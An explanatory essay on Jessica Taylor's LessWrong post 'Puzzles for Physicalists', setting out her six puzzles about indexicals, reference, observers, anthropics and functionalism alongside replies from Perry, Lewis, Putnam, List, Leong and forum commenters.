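# Jessica Taylor's "Puzzles for Physicalists"

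## What the post is and what it argues against

"Puzzles for Physicalists" is a short philosophical essay by Jessica Taylor, who posted it on the forum LessWrong on 12 March 2020 as a link to her blog, Unstable Ontology. Taylor works on agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of what it takes for something to reason, choose and act, and she is a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In the essay she poses six puzzles for anyone who thinks that a complete description of the world in the language of physics would leave nothing out:

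1. The reference of a phrase like "my phone" depends on who uses it, and Taylor argues that the neutral-looking substitutes people offer for such phrases, map coordinates for instance, depend on the user too.
2. People talked about water long before anyone knew its chemical formula, so a physicalist owes some account of what the word referred to while it had no physical definition.
3. The usual reason for believing physics is that it predicts experimental results, and that reason presupposes somebody who runs the experiments and sees the results.
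4. Anthropic reasoning, which is inference from the fact that one exists as an observer, requires a way to find observers in a physical description, and the language of physics does not include the word "observer".
5. Functionalists, who hold that what makes something a mind is what it does and not what it consists of, have perhaps the best method for finding observers, but a function seems to need someone whose purposes it serves.
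6. To say that one thing causes another is to imply that matters could have gone differently, yet someone who knew the starting state of a deterministic world could deduce the only way it will go.

Taylor says that the puzzles are "at least somewhat difficult" and that enough thought about them will unsettle many forms of physicalism. She does not conclude that physicalism is false or that physicalists have no answers. She describes herself as having located anomalies, which the standard account does not easily explain, in the hope of a theory that explains both them and what the standard account already explains well.

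Taylor calls her candidate for that theory critical agentialism. It starts from an agent and treats observing, thinking and acting as basic. Physics comes later, as a set of conjectures that the agent can test. Taylor says she developed the view by thinking about these puzzles, among others, and believes it handles them better than competing views. But the essay consists mostly of questions, and she argues for her answers elsewhere, so a reader could find all six puzzles hard and still doubt that starting from the agent makes them easier.

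### Physicalism and the view from nowhere

Physicalism is the view that everything, including minds, is either physical or determined by the physical facts. On a demanding version, talk about seeing or imagining is meaningful only if it has a definition in physical terms. A less demanding version requires only that two physically identical worlds could not differ in what anybody sees or imagines, whether or not anyone can write down the definitions.

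Taylor's essay doesn't define physicalism, and one LessWrong reader suspected her of attacking a caricature while her critics defended the best version of the view. She partly clarified her target in the comments, saying that she had no objection to an account of physics that takes "see" and "object" as starting points, and that she disagreed with physicalists who think it meaningless to talk about seeing independently of a physical definition. This is the demanding version of physicalism, and a narrower target than her title suggests. A less demanding physicalist can dismiss the puzzle about water, because she doesn't claim that every word has a physical definition at all times. She has more reason to worry about the puzzle of finding observers. The physical facts may well fix who the observers are, but that doesn't help someone who has those facts work out which parts of them are observers.

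Physicalism is also different from reductionism as a method, which explains a whole by its parts and how they interact, as when a chemist explains boiling by the motion of molecules. A commenter pointed out that outside LessWrong most people treat reductionism as a method that sometimes works, or as a hypothesis that might fail. Taylor replied that she did not mean to argue against the method, only against physicalism as a universal truth.

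Taylor thinks a particular picture of knowledge lies behind the demanding version. She calls it the view from nowhere, a phrase from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. It is a description of the world made from no standpoint, where a standpoint is the place, time and situation from which someone observes, acts and refers to things. An almanac that listed every event at every place and date, with no entry marked "here" or "now", would come close. A physical theory can look like this too, because it includes the laws and the state of the world but nothing about who is reading it. Taylor wrote in the comments on a follow-up post, *The absurdity of un-referenceable entities*, that she does not believe in views from nowhere and that the concept does not hold up to scrutiny.

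### The shopper and the two gods

An indexical is a word or phrase whose reference depends on who uses it, where and when, such as "I", "here", "now" or "my phone". The almanac has no indexicals, so it matters whether leaving them out loses anything. Philosophers were debating this decades before Taylor, and two examples from 1979 still shape the debate.

The first comes from John Perry's *The problem of the essential indexical* (1979). Perry noticed a trail of sugar on a supermarket floor. He pushed his cart down the aisle on one side of a tall counter and back up the other, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him about the mess. The trail got thicker with each trip around the counter, but he never caught up. Then he realised that he was the shopper he was chasing.

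Perry stopped, so something in his beliefs must have changed, and the philosopher Ted Sider builds his teaching handout, *Perry on the Essential Indexical*, around the question of what it was. Perry already believed that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. Coming to believe that John Perry was making a mess would not have been enough by itself. As María de Ponte notes in *Demystifying the Myth* (2022), a man who had forgotten his own name, or who thought there was another John Perry in the store, could believe that and keep walking. The same is true of any other name or description, because he would still have to believe that it applied to him. He checked his own cart because he thought "I am making a mess". Perry concluded that we cannot always replace an indexical with a description, and that some indexicals have a special connection to action.

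Perry's explanation separates what a person believes from how the person believes it. In another of his examples, a professor knows all morning that the department meeting begins at noon, but stays in his chair until he thinks "the meeting begins now", by which time he is late. On Perry's account, this thought has the same content as "the meeting begins at noon" if it occurs at noon. The professor gets up because he has moved into a different belief state. Two people can also be in the same belief state and believe different things. Perry imagines a man called Heimson who is convinced that he is David Hume. Heimson and Hume can both think "I wrote the *Treatise*", but Hume believes something true about Hume and Heimson believes something false about Heimson.

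David Lewis's example, from his 1979 paper "Attitudes De Dicto and De Se", is stranger. Two gods live in the same world and know every true proposition about it. One of them lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Each god knows all this. Neither knows which god he is. (It is fair to wonder how anyone could throw thunderbolts all day and not notice. Lewis stipulates the ignorance, and his argument needs only that it is possible.)

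Lewis used the gods to show that some knowledge is not knowledge of propositions. If a god found out that he lived on the tallest mountain, he would learn something, even though he already knew every true proposition. Lewis therefore proposed that to believe something is to ascribe a property to oneself. Each god ascribes to himself the property of living in a world with two such mountains, but neither knows whether he has the property of living on the tallest one.

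A complete physical description of the world would not help Lewis's gods, because they have failed to locate themselves in that world. The example is compatible with physicalism, though it can sound like a refutation, since the gods are not missing any extra, non-physical fact. Lewis was himself a materialist about the mind and saw no conflict. Perry keeps the principle that whether a proposition is true does not depend on who believes it or when. He gives up the idea that the proposition captures everything about a belief, including its power to move the believer. A physicalist can accept both examples and admit only that a complete description of the world would not tell its readers everything they need in order to act.

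In Taylor's view, even the phrase "the physical world" refers to something only from the standpoint of whoever uses it, so a physicalist cannot give a complete description of the world first and add the reader's location afterwards.

### Doubts about the essential indexical

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever deny that the shopper shows anything about indexicals. Their book *The Inessential Indexical* (2013) calls the entire topic "an illusion". One of their two main arguments is that the same thing happens with ordinary names. Daniel Morgan (2023), in *Islands of Perspectival Thought*, gives an example of the kind they have in mind. Someone wants to send a missile to Hesperus and knows how to send one to Phosphorus, but does nothing because he does not know that Hesperus and Phosphorus are the same planet. No indexical is involved. If swapping one name for another can stall an action, then the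 supermarket case is an instance of something quite general, and the word "I" has no special part in it.

Cappelen and Dever also argue that people can act without thinking about themselves at all. They describe a man who rescues someone while thinking only of her, not of himself or how his body is moving. Morgan sets out in detail a similar case from the philosopher Ofra Magidor. Magidor intends that Oxfam receive a donation, and she reaches into her pocket for a banknote. She forms no separate intention about her hand, just as nobody reaching into a pocket forms one about their shoulder blade. Unconscious processes select the means. Her intention is about Oxfam and doesn't include "I". An opponent can answthat intending that Oxfam receive money is really intending to bring this about oneself, which puts "I" back in. Philosophers disagree about whether this reading is right.

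Perry replied to Cappelen and Dever in a 2019 book, and de Ponte defends him, calling his critics "negationists". Perry replies in part that they misread him. He says he claimed only that in particular cases an indexical marks the difference that needs explaining, not that every action requires an indexical thought. He explains that difference by distinguishing what someone believes from how they believe it. He also accuses them of confusing two issues. His claim was that replacing "I" with "John Perry" changes how accepting the sentence affects a person, even where the truth of the sentence stays the same. He says they write as if he had claimed that the replacement can turn a true report of a belief into a false one.

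This narrows the dispute quite a lot. If Perry never said that all action needs "I", then Magidor's donation case is not a counterexample to his view. The reply is better on Heimson. Cappelen and Dever can rebuild the shopper's story with the names "Superman" and "Clark Kent", because it involves one fact believed in two ways. According to de Ponte, they cannot do the same for Heimson and Hume, who believe different things in the same way. When Heimson and Hume each think "I wrote the *Treatise*", each has a belief about himself, whereas two people who think "Superman can fly" have the same belief about the same man. Cappelen and Dever set the Heimson case aside as irrelevant, which looks like a mistake, since it is the case that separates indexicals from names. In *Are There Essential Indexicals?* (2022), Perry still holds that there are some, at least in the sense he originally meant.

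Morgan takes a position between the two camps. He thinks Magidor's recipe works for "I", so people can act without "I" thoughts, but that it cannot produce an action without a "now" thought. Explaining why someone acts may also require explaining why they act at that time rather than another. He complains that both sides argue about "I" and then assume the result applies to every other indexical. Cappelen and Dever draw a conclusion about indexicals in general, but their cases of action without indexicals all concern the first person.

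Cappelen and Dever deny that indexicals are needed to explain action. Taylor's first puzzle would remain even if they are right, because it is about how a phrase comes to pick out one object and not another just like it.

### Leong's reply

The fullest answer to Taylor came from another LessWrong writer, Chris Leong, in "A Sketch of Answers for Physicalists". Though Leong is not a physicalist, he offered a physicalist solution to each of the six puzzles. He warned that he had sketched the solutions quickly, did not claim that they were correct, and expected them all to need work. But he said plausible answers had not been very hard to find, and he doubted that any of the six puzzles was a real problem for physicalism.

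Leong and Taylor then argued in the comments about the view from nowhere. Leong suggested understanding it by analogy. When we build a model that does not contain us, we observe it from outside, as a player observes the characters in a video game, and we can suppose that something might stand in that relation to us. Taylor answered that the player's view is still a view from somewhere. The camera in *Super Mario Bros.* stays close to Mario, and *Mario Kart* needs a separate screen for each player because their characters are in different places. She said that one can always zoom out further, in space, in time or from a simulation to the world that runs it, and that the view from nowhere is perhaps the limit of that process. She was not convinced that we can refer to this limit, and she added that zooming back in to where we are from infinitely far away would take an infinite time.

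Leong asked Taylor to imagine a game instead in which the player can see all the information and the characters can see only some of it. The player still has a standpoint, as Taylor insisted, but can observe what the characters cannot. A physicalist might be satisfied with that kind of standpoint. Photographs taken from different places can show the same house, and the house does not depend on the camera even though every photograph requires one.

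## How words pick out things: a dog at given coordinates and water before chemistry

Taylor's first puzzle is about how people pick out the particular thing they want to talk about. Even if a house doesn't depend on any camera, anyone who wants to talk about it has to distinguish it from all other houses, including any exact copy.

### The dog and its double

"The dog over there" can naturally be read as shorthand for a longer phrase, such as "the dog at coordinates 37.856570, -122.284176", just as "my phone" might be short for "the phone belonging to Jessica Taylor". The longer phrases seem to pick out the same thing no matter who says them. If every indexical can be translated this way, a complete description of the world does not need indexicals.

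Taylor objects that the longer phrases are not unique either. In a very large universe, there may be a twin Earth with its own dog at the same latitude and longitude. Speakers could add more numbers to specify the planet, but they never do, and they still talk about dogs successfully. So their success cannot depend on having a description that fits only one dog in the universe. Taylor concludes that words cannot connect to things through a frame independent of every standpoint.

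The extra numbers would not take up much room. Six decimal places of a degree fix a point on the ground to within about eleven centimetres. At that precision there are 180 million possible latitudes and 360 million longitudes, so specifying one pair takes about 56 bits (yes-or-no choices). Singling out one planet among 10²² takes about 73 more. As Taylor says, the number of bits needed grows with the logarithm of the space, so doubling the number of planets adds one bit. She calls such addresses "more and more unwieldy", but this one has 129 bits, one more than a modern Internet address.

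Nobody has a catalogue of planets in which to look up a planet's number, and a catalogue would need a starting point that someone would have to specify. Longitude has the same problem, because it is measured from a line through Greenwich, and twin Earth has a Greenwich too. If the universe repeated every finite region somewhere else, no description of a region, however long, would single it out without some act of pointing.

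Taylor compares this with the way a computer refers to itself. The Internet address 127.0.0.1 always means "this computer", so it picks out a different machine depending on which one uses it, much as "I" picks out a different person depending on who says it. The address works even without a network connection. A computer could also open its own files by sending a request to its public address and having the Internet route it back, but that would be absurdly roundabout.

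Taylor also appeals to physics, where a particle affects what is near it and no influence travels faster than light. For a phrase to guide what someone sees or does, a chain of local causes has to connect that person to the thing it refers to. Light reaches the speaker's eyes from the dog across the street but not from its double. Coordinates depend on such chains too, because people read them off nearby maps and phones.

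A physicalist can accept nearly all of this. The chain from the dog to the speaker is physical, and a description of the universe from no standpoint could include it, along with the matching chain on twin Earth. The description would leave out only which speaker was reading it.

### Smith's objects and "the physical world"

Taylor says this part of her essay would be "philosophical plagiarism" if she did not cite *On the Origin of Objects*, a 1996 book by Brian Cantwell Smith about computation and metaphysics. Smith wanted to explain how thoughts and words come to be about things, without first assuming that the world divides into subjects who think and objects they think about. According to Toribio's *Extruding Intentionality from the Metaphysical Flux* (1999), Smith argues that physics provides only continuous fields spread over space and time. It has no criteria for where one thing stops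 and the next begins, so it contains no tables or dogs as such.

On Smith's account, objects appear when one part of the world keeps track of another part while out of contact with it. He imagines a super-sunflower that keeps turning at the right speed after the sun has disappeared, so it is better placed when the sun comes back. An ordinary sunflower only responds to light, but the super-sunflower can get the sun's position wrong, and Smith thinks this possibility of error comes with the separation. He uses "registration" to mean taking the world to be a certain way across such a gap.

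Taylor's dog example doesn't need a claim this radical. She asks which of two dogs a phrase picks out, whereas Smith asks what makes a stretch of matter count as one dog. Toribio admires Smith's project but thinks it fails by its own standard. Smith tries to derive the division between subject and object, but starts from an "s-region" and an "o-region", which look a lot like the same division under new names. This criticism doesn't affect Taylor's argument, which works just as well if dogs are already distinct objects before anyone describes them.

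Taylor extends the dog example to the world as a whole. People can see only the experimental results that reach them, so someone who explains "the physical world" as whatever causes those results, or as whatever the experiments have failed to rule out, is picking it out relative to their own position. "The physical world" is then deictic, like "the dog over there".

Taylor considers the reply that the laws of physics, at least, hold equally at every point in space and time. She answers that this leaves out standpoints inside a computer simulation, and that it concerns only the laws. The things the laws describe are not the same everywhere.

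### Water before anyone knew its formula

Taylor concedes that the dog example may refute only the view from nowhere, not physicalism. She thinks water is the harder case. Before chemistry, people knew water through their dealings with it. They could not have known whether its formula was H₂O or something else, say XYZ, and the formulas would have meant almost nothing to them. After chemists discovered that it was H₂O, people could define "water" as H₂O and reinterpret what earlier speakers had said. They would have done the same with XYZ if that had been the formula.

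Before water had a physical definition, someone who asked whether it was H₂O was comparing a familiar liquid with a formula to see whether they matched. A philosophy that admits only things with physical definitions cannot describe this comparison, because the liquid didn't have one yet. Taylor thinks imagination is still in that position.

The letters XYZ come from a thought experiment in Putnam's *Meaning and Reference* (1973). Putnam described a planet called Twin Earth, where the liquid in the lakes is called "water" and looks and behaves like water under normal conditions, but has a long chemical formula that he shortened to XYZ. He then imagined two speakers in 1750, one on each planet, with exactly the same thoughts and feelings. Nobody on either planet knew the chemistry yet, but in his view the two speakers were already talking about different liquids, and the word "water" on Earth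 applied to H₂O in 1750 just as much as it did in 1950.

Putnam explained this by imagining someone who points at a glass and says "this liquid is called water". Water is then whatever is the same liquid as the stuff in the glass, provided the glass doesn't contain something else, such as gin. Finding out what counts as the same liquid may take a great deal of science. A traveller from Earth in 1750 who called the liquid in Twin Earth's lakes "water" would have been wrong, even though nobody at the time knew enough chemistry to correct him.

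Putnam's argument gives Taylor the conclusion that even "water" involves a hidden act of pointing. Bernard Linsky notes that Putnam likens such words to "this" and "I", and extends the point to most general terms. But the argument gives a physicalist something more valuable, a way for a word to refer to a physical substance before anyone can define it physically. Taylor writes as though people assign the physical meaning afterwards, but if Putnam is right, chemists found out what the word had applied to all along. One objection, made in *‘Water’ and ‘Water’*, is that his argument works only with controversial assumptions about what makes something the same word.

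Taylor anticipates the reply that water was always ultimately H₂O. She compares it to the Buddhist doctrine of two truths, provisional and ultimate. She says a physicalist who draws this distinction must explain how the two are related, and meanwhile must accept as provisionally true that imagination has no physical definition. She argues that people have always relied on provisional definitions and may never reach the ultimate truth, which means nothing to them unless they can say how their own words connect with it.

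*Reductive Reference* (Yudkowsky, 2008), which Taylor lists as previous work, partly provides that connection. Yudkowsky compares a word like "snow" to a promissory note. Someone sees similar white stuff on several occasions, supposes that it has a stable cause, and names the cause "snow". The note is good if some simple boundary at the level of fundamental physics separates most of what people call snow from most of what they don't. Nobody has to know where the boundary lies, and the note is still good if people sometimes mistake plastic snow for snow. Yudkowsky admits that his own talk of seeing and naming is also made up of promissory notes, but he thinks this makes the account self-consistent, not circular.

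This seems a good answer for water, at least for a physicalist who doesn't insist on already having the definitions. It is less reassuring for imagination. Chemists had water to test, and everyone could agree on what they were testing. It is much less clear what supplying the promised definition of "imagination" would involve.

Donald Hobson, a commenter on LessWrong, thought that physical language could express the earlier uncertainty directly. If scientists know that one of two models is correct, but not which, they can say that the bottle contains H₂O if the H₂O model is true and XYZ if the XYZ model is true. On his view, "that bottle contains water" is a shorter way of saying this. Taylor replied that the H₂O model has to be true of water, and that a model with no connection to the liquid people already knew would in effect describe a fictional world. Her argument is stronger. Only someone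 who already has the two formulas can use Hobson's longer sentence, and nobody had them in 1750. The formulas are also in that sentence only because they are candidates for what the familiar liquid is.

Leong proposed giving each word two definitions. For simplicity, he supposed that "water" originally meant something transparent that feels wet and behaves like a liquid. At the high level, an object is transparent if someone can see another object through it. At the low level, a physicist describes the path of the light from the object to the brain. Leong said that a physicalist account would contain both, since the high-level definition only describes logical relations. Taylor did not object to this, because it takes "see" as a starting point.

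### Does any of this concern the world?

Commenters often complained that Taylor had drawn conclusions about reality from claims about language. Hobson said that references are about agents, not the world. Humans might say "this planet" where aliens who travel between planets use a long code number for the same planet. Another commenter said that she had shown at most that standpoints are basic to meaning, but had then treated them as basic to what exists. Taylor replied that "fundamental entity" is itself a reference, and that references are deictic.

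She developed this reply in *The absurdity of un-referenceable entities*. Her critics, as she understood them, thought that the world might contain things that nobody can refer to. But the phrase "things that nobody can refer to" refers to them, so stating the claim contradicts it. She compared these things to Kant's things-in-themselves, which nobody can observe. She found it ironic that physicalists would treat the physical world this way, since people are supposed to know about it through observation and experiment.

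Taylor allows that people can refer, if only vaguely, to things they don't know about. People in earlier centuries had no concept of caesium, but they could have spoken of the things that people would know about in 500 years.

One can refer to a class without being able to refer to each of its members, and this is a problem for Taylor's argument. A commenter gave the example of matter beyond the cosmological horizon, so far away that people on Earth can never know about it. It is not absurd to say that there are pebbles out there that nobody here will ever be able to single out. Taylor answered that "there exists an un-referenceable entity, which has properties x, y, and z" looks very much like a reference to a particular thing. But one can say that something of a certain kind exists without picking out a particular one. She also said that a reference to a class must relate in some way to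 the agent who makes it. That may be true, but the pebbles could exist without the agent.

Someone else offered the real numbers as a counterexample. There are only as many finite names as whole numbers, and more real numbers than that, so almost all real numbers seem unnameable. The commenter cousin_it sided with Taylor, pointing out that standard set theory cannot define its own notion of definability, so nobody can state within it that some numbers are undefinable in it. Taylor added that "real number" covers all of them in aggregate, while "the objective world" is meant to refer to one thing. This makes the real numbers a poor counterexample, but the pebble example doesn't depend on set theory.

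A reader of Leong's post thought Gottlob Frege had solved the problem over a century ago. Frege distinguished a phrase's sense, roughly what people grasp when they understand it, from its reference, the thing it stands for. "The largest unicorn" has a sense but stands for nothing. The reader accused Taylor of wanting "reference" to cover both sense and reference. If every intelligible noun phrase counts as a reference, then "un-referenceable reality" counts too, and no paradox follows. But the phrase may not count if a reference has to pick out some definite part of the world.

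Taylor had said in another thread that a reference need not have a referent, so "the nearest vampire" can be a valid one. This makes her conclusion true but trivial. In such a broad sense, nothing is beyond reference, since "everything there is" refers to all of it. Her critics meant that the world may contain more than anyone can pick out, which is compatible with her conclusion.

A later LessWrong post, "Referencing the Unreferencable", describes another way to talk about things that are out of reach. A programmer and a manager watch a sealed simulation that contains an artificial human and an artificial dog. The artificial human can refer to the dog by seeing it, but cannot refer to the programmer that way. It can, however, build a model in which somebody watches a simulated creature, and the manager could recognise the programmer in the model. The post calls this "reference by analogy".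 Taylor responded that her point stands once people fix on one meaning of "referenceable". She would also count the simulators of our universe as referenceable, because they would be causes of what we perceive. She is right that nobody can refer to a particular thing and deny, in the same sense, that they can refer to it, but her critics don't need to claim otherwise.

One commenter preferred to treat reference as a special case of communication rather than a basic notion, drawing on the philosophers W. V. Quine and Paul Grice. On this view, speakers choose their words by modelling how a listener will interpret them, and a sentence refers to whatever it points that imagined listener towards. Taylor said the puzzles would come back, since useful acts of communication also depend on a standpoint and use words that have no physical definition. The commenter's account at least treats reference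 as something people do, which a physicalist can hope to explain. It has more trouble with Perry's supermarket case, because he wasn't talking to anybody.

### Arguments that aim at what exists

To answer her critics, Taylor would need an argument that goes from standpoints to reality without relying on facts about words. Anton Friedrich Koch has one, which Hofweber (2015) reconstructs in *The Place of Subjects in the Metaphysics of Material Objects*. It starts from duplicates much like Taylor's two dogs. Imagine a perfectly symmetrical world with an identical cup on each side. Something must make them two cups and not one. It can't be their shape or colour, which they share, or their locations, because something would then have to make the locations different. The only remaining difference is that one cup is here and the other is there. But a cup can be "here" only from a point of view inside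 the world, so a world of material objects must contain subjects.

This is a strong conclusion to draw from an example of two cups. Hofweber points out that people usually take "here" to be an indexical way of representing an ordinary location, whereas Koch's argument requires being here to be a property of the cup itself. A physicalist can also reject the starting point and say that the cups are simply two, and that nothing further makes them so.

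Christian List has a simpler argument, and it doesn't need duplicates. List (2023), in *The first-personal argument against physicalism*, argues against physicalism in its less demanding form, so if he is right he refutes many physicalists whom Taylor leaves alone. His argument has three premises:

1. Some facts about subjective experience are first-personal and indexical, such as the fact that I am now seeing bright light.
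2. Physical facts, as people ordinarily understand them, are third-personal and non-indexical.
3. Third-personal, non-indexical facts do not fix first-personal, indexical ones.

List thinks the third premise is the least controversial, and he supports it with Lewis's example of the two gods. He represents what the gods don't know with "centered worlds". A centered world is a possible world paired with a centre, such as a particular subject in it. Two pairs can share a world and differ only in the centre. He allows that some interpretations of quantum mechanics may conflict with the second premise, but he regards them as outside the mainstream.

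The argument therefore depends mostly on the first premise, where the objection to Taylor comes up again. When List says "I am in Munich", he seems to report the same fact as someone who says "Christian List is in Munich", only in different words. List replies, following David Chalmers, that an indexical fact is at least a fact about "the world as I find it", and that this is the world that needs explaining. He also cites Nagel, who observed that one could describe every person in the world, with all their thoughts and feelings, without saying which of them one is.

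Torre and Weber (2019), in *De Se Puzzles and Frege Puzzles*, offer some help here by arguing that objective information can resolve puzzles about names but cannot by itself resolve puzzles about the self. Someone who learns that Hesperus is Phosphorus knows where to send the missile, but no amount of objective information would tell one of Lewis's gods which god he is. Still, Lewis accepted this and remained a materialist. List has to show that a god who finds out where he lives has discovered a further fact about the world, which is hard to believe when one considers both gods. One can truly think "I live on the tallest mountain" and the other can truly think "I do not". If both were simply facts about one world, that world would contradict itself. List would say that each holds from a particular god's position. But a physicalist can agree, and add that the physical facts settle what holds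 from each position.

List points out that his argument would also refute standard versions of dualism. A complete third-personal description of everyone's souls would leave out which person one is, just as a description of their brains does. So the missing indexical fact is not a problem specific to physics. List thinks first-personal facts about experience are richer than merely indexical ones, such as what year it is now, and most of the threat to physicalism comes from that extra richness. Chalmers, whom he quotes, calls the bare indexical fact "thin" beside the facts about consciousness, and thinks a materialist could accept it with far less revision to their view.

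## Finding observers in a physical description

A physicalist who is willing to accept Chalmers's thin indexical fact still has to find the observers, because a description of every particle in the universe does not specify which parts see and think. Three of Taylor's puzzles are about what could determine which parts these are.

### Why believe physics?

Taylor argues that a physicalist who denies that observers exist gives up the reason to believe physics, because successful predictions are evidence only for someone who can see the results.

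Most physicalists would rather say that observers are physical too. They might say that an observation is whatever a certain region of the brain processes. Taylor asks why that brain activity should count as an observation, something that gives a person reason to believe a theory. If the physicalist replies that physics and neuroscience have established it, the argument is circular, because people needed observations to justify physics before they could use physics to learn about brains.

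One commenter suggested that physicists can mostly use automatic recording devices instead of observers. Taylor replied that someone still has to say, in physical terms, which objects are recording devices. One could call a rock a recording device, but theorists don't take their data from a rock unless another device is observing it. The commenter did not see why a definition would be hard to find. Laboratory instruments are probably easy to define, but they matter as evidence only because somebody builds theories from their output. The philosopher Jenann Ismael (2022), in *Why physics should care about the mind*, notes that physicists often say "observation" when they mean "measurement", and state their evidence as pointer positions or marks on a photographic plate. Since the evidence ultimately comes from experience, she thinks physical theory must eventually cover the mind as well. Ismael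 is therefore asking for more physics, whereas Taylor wants to start from something other than physics.

Taylor had a similar argument on Twitter with Roko Mijic, a long-time LessWrong contributor, and posted it on the forum. Mijic said that eliminativism, which Taylor understands as the view that there are only physical things and no mental ones, had a good track record, and that a robot can sense its environment without having a soul. Taylor answered that one should adopt the theory that best explains one's own observations, and that an eliminativist cannot say what makes them one's own. Mijic proposed that one's own observations are those from sensors plugged into the hardware running "your algorithm instance". Taylor said that this instance sounded like a mental entity. Mijic agreed that eliminating his own mind would be "kind of ridiculous".

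Taylor won that exchange, but only against eliminativism. As she said herself, someone who thinks minds run on physical hardware may be a functionalist, and many functionalists are physicalists.

One reader thought that seeing red could just be a brain process, with something like a central processor as its observer. Taylor replied that nothing in physics identifies an arrangement of particles as the part that forms beliefs. People can add a "bridge law" that does, but they supply it by thinking about minds. She also repeated that the justification was circular. The reader accepted this, saying that any attempt to justify one's most basic beliefs will be circular. Another reader pointed out that physics doesn't define shopping centres either, and that people can discuss observations without first deciding whether they are physical.

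Starting neutrally seems better than accepting the circle. Someone can begin with observations, come to believe physics because of them, and later conclude that those observations were brain processes all along. Similarly, people first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly matched what felt hot and cold, then used them to show that a cellar that feels warm in winter and cool in summer hardly changes temperature. Taylor is still right that the inquiry has to begin with a notion of observation that has no physical definition yet. This is the same problem as in the water puzzle, and it is a problem only for the demanding physicalist.

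### Counting observers

In anthropic reasoning, the lack of labels for observers changes the probabilities. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and creates one observer if it lands heads and nine if it lands tails. Each observer wakes up alone in a numbered room and cannot yet see the number. How confident should an observer be that the coin landed heads?

Two standard rules give different answers. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), an observer reasons as if she were picked at random from all the observers who actually exist. She would find herself in one of the rooms however the coin landed, so her existence is no evidence about the toss, and the probability of heads stays at 1/2. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), she also treats her existence as evidence that there are many observers, and weights each outcome by the number of observers it contains. The weights are 1 for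 heads and 9 for tails, so the probability of heads is 1/10.

Now suppose that tails fills nine rooms, but five of them contain simple machines that may or may not be observers. SIA gives heads a probability of 1/10 if the machines are observers and 1/5 if they are not, because then only four of the nine rooms count. A complete physical description of all nine rooms would not settle which probability is correct.

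SSA does not escape the problem, although its first answer is 1/2 on either count. Suppose that the observer learns she is in room 1, which holds an observer whichever way the coin lands. She was certain to be there if the coin landed heads, and had one chance in nine if it landed tails, so SSA now gives heads 9/10. If only four of the nine count, it gives 4/5. (Under SIA, the same news brings heads back to 1/2 on either count.)

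Taylor thinks the need to find observers in a physical description is the most critical issue for anthropic reasoning, but she also objects to how such reasoning samples observers. She says the usual approach views the universe from nowhere and supposes that "I" am randomly placed into one of its bodies, and she asks when and where this placement happens. A commenter agreed that the picture is dualistic, since it needs a self that exists apart from the body. If you are your body, there is no coincidence to explain. *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropics*, a philosophical paper, makes a similar charge in its subtitle, "A Case of Implicit Dualism".

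Defenders of SSA can answer that it contains the words "as if", so it is only a rule for assigning probabilities and doesn't require anyone to believe in a lottery for souls. But then they need some other reason to follow it. The probabilities in an ordinary random sample arise because somebody draws from a pool that already exists, whereas observers are not in any pool before they exist.

Taylor's alternative starts with a visitor lost in an amusement park. Taylor prefers to say that the visitor knows where she is, namely right here, but not where the entrance is, rather than the reverse, because she can point to herself but not to the entrance. The visitor may also know how to get to the Ferris wheel, the food stand and her backpack, and can use this local map without knowing how it fits onto the map of the park. In the same way, Taylor says she doesn't have to find herself in a physical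 description of the universe. She is here, the Earth is under her, and, as she puts it, "I find physics relative to me".

This finds one observer without any theory of what observers are, though that observer was never hard to find. It doesn't help much with the coin. The person in the numbered room also knows that she is right here, and she still doesn't know how the coin landed. To use SIA she has to count the other observers there might be, and Taylor admits that her approach has difficulty finding other observers.

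### What a mind is for

A functionalist can search a physical description for anything that does what minds do, whether in a brain or a computer. Taylor introduces a doubt about this method with the example of a hammer. A hammer is something you can swing to apply a lot of force at once, and it can be made of stone, iron or wood. Because this definition refers to "you", whether something is a hammer depends on who might use it. Someone without arms, for example, cannot use an ordinary hammer that way.

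Taylor asks who uses a mind to observe, predict, plan and act. The user could be the mind itself or someone else who wants its services, or there could be no particular user because the mind has its function objectively. Under either of the first two answers, we need a user before we can identify the mind, so we cannot start from physics alone. The third answer requires purposes that belong to the world itself, and physics contains none. Taylor finds the idea of such purposes theological, and even inspiring, and suggests that physicalism plus theism might yield an objective functionalism.

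A commenter objected that Taylor had conflated two senses of "function". A hammer has a function in the sense that it does a job for somebody, whereas functionalists mean that different materials can realise the same mental state. Taylor replied that functions are typically performed for someone, so an account of functions without users has to add something to the analogy. She did not claim that this was impossible.

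The commenter seems right about what functionalists mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) defines a mental state by the role it plays "in the system of which it is a part", and the definition doesn't require anyone to use the state. On a typical account, pain is the state that injury tends to cause and that tends to cause wincing and a wish for it to stop.

But a functionalist still has to say when a physical system really has a given role. With a generous enough interpretation, one can match the successive states of a rock or a waterfall to the steps of almost any computation. *Abandoning functionalism: some intuition pumps* quotes a test suggested by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Suppose someone claims that a waterfall is choosing good chess moves. They would need a program to translate the water's states into moves, and Aaronson conjectures that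 this program could play equally well, with similar time and memory, if it ignored the waterfall. If he is right, the program would be choosing the moves itself, and whether the waterfall plays chess does not depend on who is looking at it.

Leong, who dislikes functionalism, proposed getting an interpretation scheme from people. Scientists could watch how humans deal with the world, scan their brains, and work out how brain states encode information. An observation would then be an update to that information that accurately matches the world, and an observer would be a system that makes such updates efficiently. Taylor called the phrase "define an interpretation scheme" incredibly vague, and said that a functionalist scheme would raise the question of users again. Her objection about vagueness is the better one. Leong's scientists also begin with humans, whom they already know to be observers.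 That is sensible, but it means they don't find their first observers in a physical description.

### Creatures on a grid

Another commenter tried to show that observers need nothing beyond physics, using the Game of Life. This is a grid of cells, each either on or off. At every step, a cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is off turns on if exactly three are. People have built working computers out of patterns of these cells. The commenter imagined a grid on which intelligent creatures have evolved. They talk, refer to things, introspect and make decisions, and someone watching from outside can understand all of it as mechanism. Some of the creatures develop theories in which pointing, or free will, or experience must be fundamental. The outsider can see that these creatures are confused, and the commenter asked why we should think we are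 any different.

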